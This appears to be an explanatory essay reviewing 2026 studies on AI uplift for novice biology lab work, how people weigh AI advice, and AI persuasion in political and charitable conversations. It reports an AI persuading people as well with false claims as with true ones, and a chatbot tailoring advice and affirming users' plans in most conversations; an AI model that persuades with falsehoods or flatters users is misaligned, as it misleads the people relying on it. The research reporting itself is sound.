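Some tasks can't be done by the system without a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do practical laboratory work. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could teach such skills to people who would misuse them.

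In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

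Too few people succeeded in either group for this comparison to show much by itself. The results are compatible with language models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that people were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with a language model. The plausible range still ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times as likely.

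The groups differed most clearly in partial progress. The group with language models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. They had more trouble with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, because the models often got these wrong. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument.

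A written instruction may be correct and still not teach the physical skill a beginner needs to carry it out. In this setting, the person has to supply that skill, so a beginner's lack of it limits what the system's answers can achieve. The trial used mid-2025 models with their safety classifiers switched off, so it is only a rough guide to what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026.

### A model of taking advice

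Why do people so often do worse with a good system than it does alone? Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyse this with a simple model of questions that have two possible answers. A person answers first, sees the system's answer, and then keeps or changes her own. Let p be the chance that she is right without help, and s the chance that the system is right. Let h be the share of the system's good corrections that she accepts, and f the share of its bad corrections that she accepts. If she never changes an answer the system agrees with, her final accuracy is

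p × s + p × (1 − s) × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × s × h.

The first term covers cases where both are right. The next covers cases where she rejects bad advice, and the last covers cases where she accepts good advice.

Suppose she is right 70% of the time and the system 90%, and that she accepts 60% of its good corrections and 40% of its bad ones. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 630. In 70 cases only she is right, and she keeps her answer in 42 of them. In 270 cases only the system is right, and she accepts its answer in 162. Her total is

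630 + 42 + 162 = 834,

or 83.4%. This is much better than her own 70% but worse than the system's 90%. She corrects 42 of the system's errors and throws away 108 of its right answers. Because good corrections are so much more common than bad ones, she would have to accept about 84% of them to match the system, without accepting any more of the bad ones.

The dermatologists were close to this example, since they accepted 64% of good corrections and 35% of bad ones. Given their accuracy and CORA's, the formula predicts that they would get 84.1% right, slightly more than the 82.6% they reached. One reason for the difference is that the formula assumes the person's errors are independent of the system's, while the doctors and CORA tended to miss the same questions. A few doctors also changed a right answer even though CORA agreed with it.

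Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten datasets from earlier experiments, covering over 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopies, faked videos, online reviews, news headlines and whether offenders would be arrested again. On average, people accepted only 34% of good corrections, but they kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the system was wrong. At those rates, the person in the example would reach only about 78%.

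The model separates two possible reasons for poor results: people are bad at telling good advice from bad, or they are too reluctant to take advice. In the example, a person who can't tell the difference would do best to accept every answer, which gives her the system's 90% accuracy but makes her unnecessary. One of the ten datasets came close to this extreme. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the system was right 87% of the time.

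### Breaking ties with a second person

Berger and colleagues recommend an arrangement in which nobody sees the system's answer before giving their own. A person and the system each answer independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without knowing what either of them said. If both people are right with chance p, and all errors are independent, the accuracy is

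p × s + p × (1 − s) × p + (1 − p) × s × p.

The table compares this with giving advice to one person, who again accepts 60% of good corrections and 40% of bad ones.

| Person alone | System alone | One person with advice | Second person breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 83.4% | 86.8% |
| 80% | 85% | 85.4% | 91.2% |

Breaking ties works better than advice in both rows, but only in the lower one does it clearly improve on the system. With two possible answers, the method amounts to a majority vote among two people and the system. It departs from the system's answer only if both people disagree with it, so it beats the system if they are more often right than wrong when that happens. This requires

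(p ÷ (1 − p))² > s ÷ (1 − s).

For people who are right 70% of the time, the left side is about 5.4. A system that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9, so the two people are usually wrong when they outvote it. They could improve only a system that is right less than about 84% of the time. For people who are right 80% of the time, the left side is 16, well above the odds of 5.7 for a system that is right 85% of the time. If systems continue to improve and people don't, this method will eventually stop helping as well.

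The tie-break method's 91.2% accuracy assumes that the voters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that 10% of cases, such as harmless-looking moles that are in fact cancer, fool every voter, and that the overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%. The method then reaches about 88%, because voting can't correct an error that all the voters make.

The second person supported the system 71% of the time when it was right and the first person disagreed with it, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. People who received the system's answer as advice were much better at resisting its errors.

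Even so, the tie-break method gave better results than advice in all ten datasets. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was about 4.5 overall. The systems were right 77% of the time on average, so the benefit of supporting them more often when they were right outweighed the extra errors. Explaining the system's answers didn't remove the advantage. The tie-break method did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all of which involved the fake hotel reviews.

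These results come from combining answers that people had already given separately, not from observing a clinic that worked this way. People might be less careful if they knew that someone else would settle any disagreement. The method also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital could save its most experienced doctors for those cases, but it would still have to pay them.

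### How persuasive can a conversation be?

In most of these experiments, the system was meant to give the right answer. An oracle that chose its answers for their effects would be more like a campaigner, and readers might resist its answers less than they resist good medical advice.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied how well AI persuades people when someone tells it to. In the first experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

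The AI moved people's ratings by about 14 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the debaters moved them by about 8 points more. After the debaters practised with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, their effect rose to nearly 10 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI normally replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average. When the researchers made it write more like a person, by limiting its replies to about 55 words and delaying them by about 92 seconds, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. These limits also reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, those that made more claims changed people's minds more.

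False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to. This is evidence against the idea that readers will notice when an oracle misleads them. The result for shorter messages gives some support to limiting the length of an oracle's answers, but an AI limited to shorter messages still persuaded people as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

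The effects on attitudes mostly faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Two experiments on giving money

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would donate money. Participants chatted with either an AI or a professional fundraiser from a company that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

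Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no statistically significant effect of advice on donations. Participants decided how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The average donation was £25.80 among those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant, and £30.40 among those who had no advice. The evidence that advice had no effect was only weak to moderate.

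The two experiments look contradictory until one compares what the participants and the AI were doing.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Maier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the AI | Persuade people to donate | Give advice on the decision |
| AI model | Claude Opus 4.6 | ChatGPT-5.5 |
| Money at stake | A £1 bonus | A £97 prize, if they won it |
| People making the decision | 2,888 | About 420 |
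| Length of conversation | About 10 minutes | About 4 minutes with the AI |
| Comparison | A chat about something else | No chat |

The smaller number of participants can't explain the difference. An effect as large as the one on the £1 bonus would have raised the average donation from the £97 prize by about £20. Maier and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the AI raising donations by more than about £1 compared with no advice, and are compatible with it reducing them by as much as £10.

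The instruction to persuade is the most likely explanation. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount to participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It seems to have adapted its advice to the person asking. It affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and participants found it more trustworthy and convincing.

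The average donation may also stay the same even though individual decisions change, for example if an adviser encourages generous people to give more and cautious people to keep more. The other differences could matter too, since it is easier to give away part of £1 than part of £97, and a longer conversation leaves more time to persuade someone. To isolate the effect of the instruction, researchers would need to use one model and one sum of money, and randomly vary whether they tell the model to persuade people or just to advise them.

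A system can also push people in one direction even when no one has told it to persuade them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment in healthcare, found that chatbots from different developers vary widely in how cautious they are about medication. It argues that this caution must reflect the developers' choices, because the medical evidence is the same for all of them. Since the chatbots differ, they can't all be neutral, although one of them might have the balance right. A patient who asks only one chatbot can't tell from its answer whether it is more cautious than the others.
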